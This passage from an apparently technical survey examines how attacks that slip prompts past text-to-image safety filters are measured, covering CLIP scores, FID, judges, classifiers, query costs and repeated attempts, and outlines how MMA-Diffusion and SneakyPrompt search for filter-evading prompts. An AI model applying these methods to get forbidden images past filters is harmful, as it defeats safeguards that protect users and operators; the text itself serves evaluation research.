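Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects. They gave it pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the objects' attributes swapped, and counted how often CLIP scored the correct caption higher. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, it did so 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

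The failure might arise because the encoders don't capture which colour belongs to which object, or because the comparison between text and image doesn't use that information. To test this, the team trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the embeddings of one encoder at a time. One probe, for example, predicted the colour of the cube. On combinations of colour and object absent from the training data, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time for image embeddings and 99% to 100% for text embeddings. Guessing would have been right 12% or 25% of the time, depending on the dataset.

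Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that both encoders store the binding, but that CLIP's training did not make them express it in matching ways, so the cosine misses it. When the team trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, the probes' accuracy fell to 66% on images but only to 85% on text, which makes the text result less conclusive than the image result. Stronger evidence is that a single linear transformation of the text embeddings, trained on captions with swapped attributes, made CLIP considerably better at choosing the right caption. A transformation that simple could not have supplied the information if the embeddings had lacked it. The ordinary CLIP score doesn't include the transformation, so it still barely detects swapped attributes.

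An omission can also leave the score high. Zheng and colleagues observe that a picture of a clothed person may score highly against a prompt for a nude one, because the two share most of their content. The same is true of the picture of the sofa without the cat. Filters make such omissions likely, because removing the forbidden element is the easiest way to get a picture past them. Zheng and colleagues' observation also weakens their claim that JANUS's high CLIP scores show strong fidelity to the intended concepts.

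### Measures that leave out the picture or the prompt

Text-to-text similarity, cos(E(p), E(pₜ)), saves computation during a search, but it does not measure the picture, so it can underestimate or overestimate how well the picture matches the target. PEZ's substitute for the word "Afghan" reproduced the photograph although its text had drifted. Because generation is random, a text close to the target can still produce a poor picture. A text filter that compares embeddings also penalises closeness to forbidden words, so successful prompts may have low text similarity for reasons unrelated to the picture.

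Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest that comparing two texts may preserve more information about which colour belongs to which object than comparing a text with an image. But they don't show that cosine similarity is sensitive to that information. A probe can detect one property and ignore the rest of the embedding, whereas cosine similarity depends on the whole embedding, and two captions that differ only in swapped colours have nearly everything in common.

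FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image classifier converts each picture into a list of features, and the program computes each set's mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, two sets with means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 have an FID of 4 + 1 = 5.

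FID's formula includes neither the target prompt nor the adversarial prompt, which Miyamoto and colleagues give as its main weakness. The target prompts can still affect FID through the reference set. In the defence-profiling paper, this set consists of ten pictures for each target prompt, generated by Stable Diffusion without its filters. A low FID then means that the attack's pictures, taken together, resemble what the target prompts would have produced, but not that each picture matches its own prompt. If the prompt for a cat produced a dog and the prompt for a dog produced a cat, FID would not change, because the set would contain the same two pictures. Blurring, a different style or a different generator can raise FID without any change of meaning. A small number of images can also raise it, which puts methods with few successes at a disadvantage.

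Perplexity involves no picture and no target prompt. A language model reads the adversarial prompt and estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is higher when a language model gives the tokens in a prompt lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. "A dog is sleeping on the sofa" has low perplexity whether the target was a dog or a cat. "Sofa cat red asleep sunny" has high perplexity, although a generator might draw the right picture from it. Perplexity reflects fluency, which is relevant to whether a filter or a moderator would notice something odd about the prompt. A few nonsense strings can dominate an average, so average perplexity needs careful interpretation. In the defence-profiling paper, average perplexity under GPT-2 ranged from about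 49 for one method to more than 10,000 for another.

### Questions about the picture

Question-answering measures break the target prompt into parts and check each one. In Miyamoto and colleagues' version, ChatGPT turns the text into short questions to which the answer should be "yes", and a second model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers. It ranked the correct caption first in all six examples where the CLIP score got the order wrong.

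For the cat on the sofa, the questions might be whether there is a cat, whether it is asleep, whether there is a sofa, whether the sofa is red and whether the room is sunny. A picture without the cat gets three out of five, or 0.6. Soft-TIFA, a newer version, uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If the five probabilities for the same picture are 0.02, 0.05, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, their arithmetic mean is 0.59, but their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.25. *LogicVal* notes that the geometric mean drops sharply if any single answer is wrong. The geometric mean is therefore better when one element matters more than the rest, although reading the answer to the cat question directly is better still.

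VQAScore asks only one question. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) gives its form: does this figure show the text of the prompt? The score is the probability that the model answers "yes". This keeps the whole scene in view but can miss small errors. Ramos and colleagues' own measure, DEPICT, averages a whole-prompt score with a question-by-question one. They report these rank correlations with human ratings:

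| Measure | Model behind it | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| DSG (separate questions, yes or no) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.437 | 0.610 | 0.489 |
| Soft-TIFA (separate questions, probabilities) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.418 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| VQAScore (one question) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
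| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Every question-based measure performs much better than the CLIP score. Neither asking separate questions nor asking a single question is best in every case, and the model used matters about as much as the procedure. On TIFA160, *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* reports a correlation of 0.57 for DSG using an older model, while Ramos and colleagues obtained 0.67 using Qwen3.5-27B. TIFA160 contains 160 prompts and pictures from five generators from 2022 or earlier, so these correlations may not hold for newer generators or for pictures from adversarial prompts.

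Ramos and colleagues also identify a flaw in measures that expect "yes" every time. For the prompt "a red sofa with no cat", a program may ask whether there is a cat, and a correct picture then gets a "no" and loses marks. On a benchmark of negated descriptions, Soft-TIFA chose correctly 19% of the time, which was worse than guessing. DEPICT's remedy is to have the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, and to reward agreement:

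a = p_image · p_text + p̄_image · p̄_text

Here p is the probability of "yes" and p̄ the probability of "no". If both probabilities of "yes" are 0.05 and both of "no" are 0.95, the agreement is 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, whereas scoring the picture by its probability of "yes" alone would give 0.05. The change raised accuracy on negation to 88%, compared with 85% for VQAScore, which never splits the prompt.

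Evaluators can also become outdated. The older benchmark GenEval checks pictures with an object detector and CLIP, and Kamath, Hu and Ghazvininejad (2025) found that its results agree less with human judgement as generators improve. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 of the paper's pictures that GenEval had rejected and rated 190 of them correct. No human panel confirmed those 190 ratings, but a detector that fails on modern pictures would make an attack on a new generator look less faithful than it was.

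### Vision-language judges

A vision-language judge is a general model that receives the picture and written instructions, then answers a yes-or-no question or gives a mark, typically from 1 to 5. Recent validation studies often report high agreement with people. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. In *T2LSC-Bench* (2026), agreement on three kinds of judgement ranged from 90.0% to 95.5%. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested 120 pictures and found 91% agreement on whether a concept was absent, while the judge's marks for how well the picture fitted the prompt correlated with human marks at 0.71.

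How often an automatic judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question. On the 117 questions in *GenOlympiad* that need specific evidence from the picture, the judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly, and 91.5% when an added step grounded its answer in evidence. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested more abstract judgements, about the social values that a picture conveys. One of its automatic methods agreed with the human majority on 186 of 240 cases (77.5%), but mostly on cases where neither found the value. People found it in 73 of the 240 cases, and the method in only 19.

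Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides had answered at random, each keeping its actual proportions of answers. For the 240 cases, pₑ is about 0.66, which makes kappa about 0.33. In *T2LSC-Bench*, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.84. A judge of adversarial prompts needs a high kappa because, when successes are rare, even a useless judge that always answers "no" has high agreement.

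Errors in the other direction inflate success rates. *T2LSC-Bench* uses a judge to check, among other things, whether the meaning of a piece of text has leaked into the rest of the picture. About one in six of the judge's positive findings was wrong, and it tended to mistake ambiguous details for leakage. A judge that is told the target prompt and then shown an ambiguous picture may make the same kind of mistake.

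Averages over many pictures are more reliable than single verdicts. In *WeGenBench* (2026), an automatic judge's ranking of generators had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's ranking, but the judge scored 0.75 at telling which of two pictures was better, where guessing would score 0.5. An attack success rate combines many single verdicts, so random errors partly cancel out, but errors that favour one method's style of picture do not.

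Model judges do not always beat the CLIP score. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) used a vision-language judge and CLIP separately to pick the best of several pictures for prompts about particular cultures. CLIP picked a worse-than-average picture 28.0% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the judge. The comparison was exploratory, and choosing among pictures that mostly fit the prompt is a different task from noticing that something is missing.

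### Content classifiers

A content classifier checks a picture for prohibited content and does not use the target prompt. NudeNet and Q16 appear in many studies. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and assigns a confidence to each. Q16 covers inappropriate content more generally by comparing the picture's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings for safe and unsafe content. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that both have a fixed vocabulary and miss categories such as propaganda.

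Researchers choose the classifier's threshold themselves. NudeNet's was 0.5 in *AEGIS* (2026), 0.6 in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) and 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which used the higher value because lower ones produced false positives. A picture with a confidence of 0.7 would count as a success under the first two thresholds and a failure under the third. The defence-profiling paper raised Q16's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.9, also because of false positives. Attack success rates from studies with different thresholds are therefore not comparable, even if the studies use the same classifier.

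Validation results vary just as much. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a second classifier on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%.

Even an accurate classifier can report many false successes when real ones are rare. Suppose 100 pictures pass a filter and 10 of them contain the forbidden cat. A detector that finds 90% of cats but also reports a cat in 10% of the other pictures will flag 9 pictures with a cat and 9 without. Half of the apparent successes are then errors, although the detector classifies 90 of the 100 pictures correctly.

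Researchers sometimes use the same classifier to steer a system and to grade it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) warns about this circularity in work on defences, where NudeNet guided the generation and then measured its safety. Searches for adversarial prompts carry the same risk, because a program that keeps changing a prompt until a classifier reports success will end up with some pictures that the classifier mislabels. Grading with a second model helps but introduces other problems. In the same study, GPT-4o refused to score some unsafe pictures, and the researchers counted every refusal as unsafe.

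Agreement between two classifiers is also limited evidence. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between the safety scores of GPT-4o and Q16 across different models and settings. The two would therefore rank the settings similarly, but the correlation does not show that they agree on individual pictures or that either matches human judgement.

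### Human rating

Human judgments are the standard for all the other measures, but people disagree most about the kinds of content that filters are supposed to block. For *RISE* (2026), members of the research team labelled about 1,300 generated pictures. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. No automatic judge can closely match raters who differ this much, and some of its apparent errors reflect their disagreement about the category. The raters were also assessing their own team's method, which is a reason to prefer outside raters who don't know which method made each picture.

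Labelling every picture by hand takes a lot of work, so *RISE* combines human and model ratings. A model judge scores all the pictures, people check a sample, and the study multiplies the judge's success rate by the share of its positive findings that people confirmed. If the judge reports 40% success and people confirm 80% of the positives in the sample, the corrected rate is 32%. The correction removes false positives but doesn't add successes the judge missed. Where the judge found very few successes, people reviewed all the pictures, because most positives could have been false.

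How human ratings are collected can change which measure looks best. In *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how the prompt set, the form of the human ratings and the evaluation task affect results, and found that a single subset of data is a poor basis for general conclusions about a measure. A measure's correlation with human ratings on harmless captions is therefore only indirect evidence of how it will behave on pictures from adversarial prompts.

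### Averages over successes

Most papers calculate the average CLIP score only over pictures that count as successes. This can make a stronger method look less faithful. Suppose that two invented methods each try the same 100 target prompts. Method A succeeds on 20 easy ones, with an average CLIP score of 0.31. Method B succeeds on the same 20, also at 0.31, and on 50 harder ones at 0.27. Its average is

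(20 × 0.31 + 50 × 0.27) / 70 ≈ 0.28

A table would show 0.31 for method A and 0.28 for method B, although B matched A on every prompt where A succeeded and also succeeded on 50 more where A failed.

The defence-profiling paper raises this problem in its own comparison. Its method succeeded on more than 70% of the prompts with an average CLIP score of about 0.30, while a rival succeeded on 47% with 0.33. The paper argues that the weaker methods scored higher because they were averaged over smaller and easier sets of prompts. That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if the new method kept less of the meaning. Comparing the methods on the prompts where both succeeded would separate the two explanations.

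A pass mark adds another form of selection. When the paper required a CLIP score of at least 0.26, the average score rose in 15 of 16 comparisons. The rule removes the lowest scores from the average, so a rise doesn't mean that the pictures were more faithful. Removing low scores can't lower an average, so the one fall must have another cause. A study that generates several pictures per prompt and reports the best one raises its average in a similar way. To avoid these effects, a study can report the share of all target prompts for which a picture passed the filter and met a fixed test of meaning. In the invented example, that share is 20% for A and 70% for B if the pass mark is low enough that all the successful pictures meet it.

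### Matching the measure to the question

*JoLT* (2026) compared nine measures of how well pictures fit their prompts and relied on human raters for its main claims. Only closely related measures agreed strongly. Two versions of DSG, for example, had a correlation of 0.88, so reporting both would add little. Measures from different families can disagree because they detect different things. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, uses one set of instructions to have the judge assess how well the picture fits the prompt while ignoring safety, and a separate score to record whether the picture contains the intended harm.

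For adversarial prompts, the validation results support the following combinations:

| Question | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Does the picture contain the element that made the request a target? | A content classifier or a direct yes-or-no question to a model judge, with people checking a sample |
| Are the other details present and attached to the right objects? | Separate questions about each detail, together with one question about the whole prompt |
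| Which of two methods keeps more of the meaning? | The same question-based scores on the target prompts where both succeeded, next to each method's success rate over all target prompts |
| Do the pictures as a group resemble unfiltered ones? | FID against pictures made from the target prompts, with equal numbers of pictures for each method |
| Would the wording of the prompt look suspicious? | Perplexity, or human readers |
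| Is a candidate worth generating during a search? | Text-to-text similarity, with a different measure for the finished picture |

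## How the cost of a search is counted

Researchers report the cost of finding an adversarial prompt in several units, most often queries or time. Each unit leaves something out:

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Requests sent to the system under attack, whether answered or refused | Computation on the searcher's own machine |
| Calls to surrogate or helper models | Uses of other models to score, rewrite or judge candidates | How much computation each call takes |
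| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish | The hardware, and how much of the work ran in parallel |
| GPU-hours | Number of graphics processors multiplied by hours of use | The type of processor, and computation on the target's servers |
| Peak memory | The most memory that the search needs at any moment | How long the search runs |
| Training cost | Queries or computation spent once, before the first target prompt | How many target prompts share the expense |
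| Money | Fees for queries and rented hardware | Labour, hardware already owned, and later price changes |

Yang and colleagues report the "number of online queries", meaning requests sent to the image generator during a search. This number excludes calls to the surrogate encoder. One version of their program relies more on the surrogate, which lowers the number of online queries but also somewhat reduces image quality and the bypass rate. A lower query count can therefore mean that the program has moved work to the searcher's own machine.

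Counting only final responses can greatly understate the work a search takes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on language models. One of them, GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step. That is 128,000 candidates for each prompt it optimised, but the study evaluated only one final response per request. Another attack used no gradients and up to 25 responses per request. If only these responses are counted, GCG appears to take up to 25 times less work than the other attack.

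Wall-clock time and GPU-hours also differ. Four GPUs running for half an hour and one GPU running for two hours both use two GPU-hours, but the single GPU takes four times as long. Memory determines whether the search can run on a given machine.

Expressing cost in money makes queries and rented hardware comparable. The expense can also limit research. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which studied small changes to pictures that fool image classifiers, left most rival methods out of one comparison because some might have cost up to $150 per image.

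### Refused queries

In a plain query count, a refusal counts the same as a returned image. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries flagged as harmful should count for more, because they can lead to slower service or a suspended account. Their attacks on classifiers made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than earlier attacks, but some needed many more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises the idea by giving each type of query its own weight.

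Suppose an ordinary query counts as 1 unit and a refused one as 10. A search with 5 ordinary and 15 refused queries totals 5 + 150 = 155 units, while one with 36 ordinary and 4 refused queries totals 36 + 40 = 76 units, despite sending twice as many queries. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, and operators rarely publish what a refusal leads to, so reporting the two counts separately is more useful than combining them in a weighted sum.

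### Queries or time

*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, OptJail, with earlier ones by wall-clock time because the methods query different components. Some call a text encoder, some a safety filter and some the image generator. These calls require such different amounts of computation that adding them up would mean little.

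Some methods produce a fixed prompt without consulting the filter. For these, Chen and colleagues estimate the time per success by dividing the average time per attempt by the bypass rate. If an attempt takes 10 seconds and 20% of the prompts pass, the estimate is 10 / 0.2 = 50 seconds. This accounts for prompts that the filter blocks, but not for those that pass and lose the target's meaning. If only half of the prompts that pass produce the right picture, each right picture takes an average of 100 seconds.

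The case for counting queries comes from research on optimisation. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform that compares optimisation programs by counting how often each one evaluates a candidate. It doesn't use processor time because that also depends on the programming language, coding style and machine. A query count from 2023 still means the same thing on faster hardware. Hansen and colleagues say researchers can usually adjust the counts afterwards when a program's own calculations take up most of the time.

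That adjustment requires recording how long each evaluation takes. The platform's guide to running experiments, also titled *COCO* (2016), recommends reporting the time per evaluation together with the setup, language, compiler and machine. For adversarial prompts, the equivalent is reporting the number of calls of each kind and the time per call on named hardware. Readers can then calculate a total for their own machines, which they can't do from wall-clock time alone.

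### Cost per success

Whatever the unit, the cost per success is

(F + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / S

where F is any fixed cost, such as training, cᵢ is the cost of the search for target prompt i, and S is the number of successes. The sum includes every search, whether or not it succeeded. Without the fixed cost, this is the standard measure in optimisation research, which *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) calls the expected running time.

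Suppose that a program searches for adversarial prompts for 100 targets. It succeeds on 40 of them after 20 queries each, and stops at a cap of 60 queries on the other 60. The total is 40 × 20 + 60 × 60 = 4,400 queries, from which a paper could report any of three averages:

| Average | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Per successful search, ignoring failures | 800 / 40 | 20 |
| Per target prompt | 4,400 / 100 | 44 |
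| Per success | 4,400 / 40 | 110 |

Each success takes an average of 110 queries, counting 20 for the successful search and 60 for each of the 1.5 failed searches that accompany it on average (20 + 1.5 × 60 = 110). An Images 2.0 picture typically costs $0.04 to $0.35 per query, so 110 queries cost $4.40 to $38.50. Counting only the successful searches would give $0.80 to $7.

Leaving out failures can also distort comparisons between methods. The paper *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which is about fooling image classifiers, first reported average queries for successful attacks only. Its supplement included failed attacks and counted each as 10,000 queries, the maximum allowed. By this count, the full method needed fewer queries on average than a simplified version because it failed less often.

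Averaging queries only over successful attacks makes a method look less efficient if it solves hard cases, which take more queries. Solving those cases can also lower its average CLIP score. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) therefore adds a comparison on only the images that the weakest rival had solved. The paper's method used 33% fewer queries than a stronger rival when each method's average covered its own successes, and 53% fewer on the shared images. Using a shared set makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure how many queries the harder cases need.

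The median doesn't solve the problem either. In the example above, more than half of the searches fail, so the median over all 100 is just the cap of 60 queries.

### Caps and stopping rules

The cap affects the cost per success even when the search itself stays the same. With a cap of 20 queries, the program in the example would still succeed on the same 40 targets, but each failure would use only 20 queries, so the cost per success would fall from 110 queries to 50. With a cap of 200 and no further successes, it would rise to 320. If 30 of the 60 remaining targets succeeded at exactly 100 queries, a cap of 100 would give (800 + 30 × 100 + 30 × 100) / 70 ≈ 97 queries per success.

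Hansen and colleagues regard a stopping rule as relevant when it is part of the method, since anyone using the method has to decide when to give up. But they warn that a cap researchers impose only for the experiment can make a method's cost look too high at or beyond that limit, particularly if the method succeeds less than half the time, as in the example.

Applying the average number of queries per success to every run assumes that the runs have similar distributions of query counts, which is often untrue across different target prompts. An average of 110 queries per success may cover an easy target that needs 20 queries and a hard one for which the program can find no adversarial prompt. The average is also unstable when successes are rare. If one of 100 runs succeeds after 20 queries and the other 99 fail after 60 each, the average is 5,960 queries per success. A second success after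 20 queries would reduce it to 2,960. With no successes, the average is undefined, and researchers can report only that 6,000 queries found no adversarial prompt.

A curve showing the share of targets solved within each number of queries depends much less on a single cap. Failed searches stay in the denominator, so the curve for the example would rise to 40% at 20 queries and stay there until 60.

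Nguyen and colleagues show why a single budget can mislead. On one language model, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 responses per request, while one that places them in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When each was allowed up to five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers tested only 50 requests and did not repeat the full experiment.

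Researchers can give every method 60 queries and compare the CLIP scores, or set a required score and compare how many queries each method needs to reach it. Hansen and colleagues prefer to fix the target quality, because "half as many queries" has a clear meaning whereas a doubled quality score usually doesn't. CLIP scores have the same problem, since a rise from 0.26 to 0.28 doesn't indicate how much harder the search became.

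### Spreading a fixed cost

Some methods train a model once and then need few queries for each new target. Suppose method A uses 5,000 queries for training and 2 per target prompt, while method B needs no training and uses 30 per prompt. For n prompts, A uses 5,000 + 2n queries and B uses 30n. The totals are equal when n = 5,000 / 28 ≈ 178.6, so A uses fewer queries in total from the 179th prompt.

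| Target prompts | Method A, queries per prompt | Method B, queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 30 |
| 179 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 30 |

A paper that tested 100 prompts and left out training would report 2 queries per prompt for method A, although the experiment used 52. Success rates also change the number of prompts at which A starts to need fewer queries than B. If A succeeds on 50% of the targets and B on 80%, and each method's queries per search stay the same, B uses 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 queries per success, and A uses fewer only from the 299th prompt.

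These calculations assume that training remains useful. If the operator changes the filter after every 100 prompts and the searcher has to retrain each time, method A never catches up. If the searcher trains on their own hardware, the GPU-hours can't be added to the queries without a common unit such as money.

Re-using an adversarial prompt also spreads the queries used to find it over more pictures. Yang and colleagues report no query count for re-use because it requires no new search. But each new picture still takes a query, and some will fail. If a search takes 20 queries and ten further uses of the prompt give seven acceptable pictures, each acceptable picture has taken an average of (20 + 10) / 7 ≈ 4.3 queries.

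### What repeated attempts add

The simplest search asks again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 10%, allowing eight attempts raises the attack success rate from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%, but doesn't make the method more efficient. If the program stops at the first success, it still averages 1 / 0.1 = 10 queries per success, whatever the limit on attempts. If it always makes all eight attempts and counts at most one success per target, the average rises to 8 / 0.57 ≈ 14 queries per success. *COCO* (2016), a third paper about the optimisation platform, notes that restarting a program likewise tends to raise its success rate but generally doesn't change its measured performance, because the additional successes take longer.

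Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that ignored this effect. One attack on a language model had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first attack had 392 responses per request and was counted as successful if any of them succeeded, while the second had only one response per request. Even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts.

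In practice, repeated attempts help less than the formula suggests because their outcomes are correlated. When a program resends the same prompt to an image generator, only the starting noise changes. A keyword filter that blocked the prompt once will block it every time. If the encoder places the prompt close to "dog" instead of "cat", new noise will mostly produce more dogs. Changing the wording each time removes some of this correlation, but some targets remain harder than others.

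The effect depends on how the chances of success vary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model them with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Its parameters α and β determine its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). In each row of this invented example, the average chance of success on one attempt is 10%:

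| Chances of success | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every prompt | 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 3.6 | 10% | 39% | 75% |
| 50% for a fifth of the prompts, 0% for the rest | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% for a tenth of the prompts, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under the Beta model, the share of targets still unsolved after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. With α = 0.4, doubling N removes only about 24% of the remaining failures. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, and their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They tested language models, so the fitted values may not apply to image generators.

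When prompts differ in their chance of success, further attempts also take more queries per success. In the third row of the table, a single attempt per prompt takes 10 queries per success. Allowing up to eight attempts, and stopping at the first success, takes about 34, because most of the additional queries go to prompts that never work. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

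More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of reporting at least one success in 50 failed attempts. If a search stops at the first reported success, such an error would make it seem to need fewer attempts than it does.

A prompt that works once may fail when reused. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), success rates can drop sharply when prompts must succeed repeatedly, because some passed the single test by chance. For example, a prompt that works half the time has only a 12.5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Finding a dependable prompt therefore takes more searching than finding one that works once.

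### What a paper needs to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't correct this afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records. Nguyen and colleagues list what such records should contain for language models. Adapted to image generators, and combined with the points above, a comparable account of cost needs:

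- **The test of success:** the thresholds for meaning and content, the judge, and whether one success is enough or the prompt has to work repeatedly.
- **Every search:** the number of target prompts, successes and failures, with the cost of each search and of any failed calls or retries.
- **The limits:** the cap on queries, the number of pictures per query, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping.
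- **Calls by type:** queries to the target, divided into pictures and refusals, and separate counts for encoders, language models, judges and gradient calculations.
- **Computation:** time per call, GPU-hours, peak memory and the hardware used.
- **Fixed costs:** training and any earlier search whose prompts the method re-uses, stated separately from the cost per target.
- **Prices:** the fee per query and the date, if the paper gives a cost in money.
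- **A matched baseline:** the unaltered target prompts, sent as many times as the method was allowed to query.
- **Results at several budgets:** the share of all target prompts solved within each number of queries.

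## Experiments with token-by-token search

A program that replaces a prompt's tokens one at a time needs feedback on whether each replacement helped. MMA-Diffusion gets this feedback from gradients in a surrogate encoder, SneakyPrompt from the target's responses, and TCBS-Attack from the filters' outputs for a group of candidate prompts. The three original experiments used different filters and success criteria, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In 2026 Zheng and colleagues ran MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt alongside their own method, JANUS, on a newer generator, but several of their figures are inconsistent with each other.

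### Gradients from a surrogate encoder

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts whose text embeddings are as close as possible to the target prompt's. This is the text-to-text objective, cos(E(p), E(pₜ)). The search starts from random tokens, so the result need not share any wording with the target. It then replaces tokens using a gradient-guided method much like GCG, excluding words on a list of sensitive terms.

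The search ran entirely on the public encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sent no queries to the target. The team used 1,000 image captions as target prompts. They tried the resulting prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on SDXL, a later model with different text encoders, and on SLD, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers each generation away from unsafe concepts. Averaged over three content detectors, the attack success rates were:

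| Generator | One image per prompt | Four images per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.5% | 83.4% |
| SDXL | 44.8% | 73.7% |
| SLD | 53.4% | 76.7% |

The only text filter in this test was a keyword list, which the prompts passed by design. An attempt counted as a success if a detector found prohibited content, whether or not the rest of the picture matched the caption, so the success rates don't measure how much of the caption's other meaning was kept. The main paper gives neither a CLIP score nor a running time.

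The team did find semantic drift in prompts about well-known people. The program could not use their names, and the pictures often showed someone associated with the intended person, such as Barack Obama instead of Joe Biden. On Midjourney, all the prompts about well-known people passed the filter, but fewer than half produced an acceptable picture in four tries. The problem resembles the invented example in which the search could not use the word "cat" and found nothing closer than "lion".

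MMA-Diffusion's lead over an older method, a greedy search, was smaller than the paper's averages suggest. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the greedy search had success rates of 37.9%, 35.9% and 36.9% according to the three detectors. These average 36.9%, but the paper reports 29.1%. MMA-Diffusion's success rate is still more than twice the corrected average.

### Reinforcement learning on the target's responses

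SneakyPrompt, from Yang and colleagues, keeps most of the target prompt and replaces only the words most likely to trigger the filter. A small neural network chooses the replacement tokens, and the program sends each candidate prompt to the image generator. If the generator returns a picture, the network's reward is the picture's CLIP similarity to the target prompt. If the filter blocks the request, the network gets a penalty that grows as the search continues. The search can stop once a picture's similarity reaches 0.26, a threshold that Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) later applied to every method they reproduced in *PixJail*.

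In the paper's first version, from May 2023, the team tested the program on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind each of six filters in turn. The average number of queries ranged from 2.3 for a keyword list to 22.3 for a classifier of CLIP image embeddings. The success rate was 100% for four filters, 99.4% for the dog and cat classifier and 78.8% for a text classifier.

Yang and colleagues call this a bypass rate, but it is closer to an attack success rate because they count only prompts that also keep the target's meaning. They say they divided by the total number of queries, which can't be right. Against the filter that ships with Stable Diffusion, the program averaged 9.5 queries per search and reportedly succeeded every time, so dividing successes by queries would give about 10.5% instead of 100%. They presumably divided by the number of target prompts.

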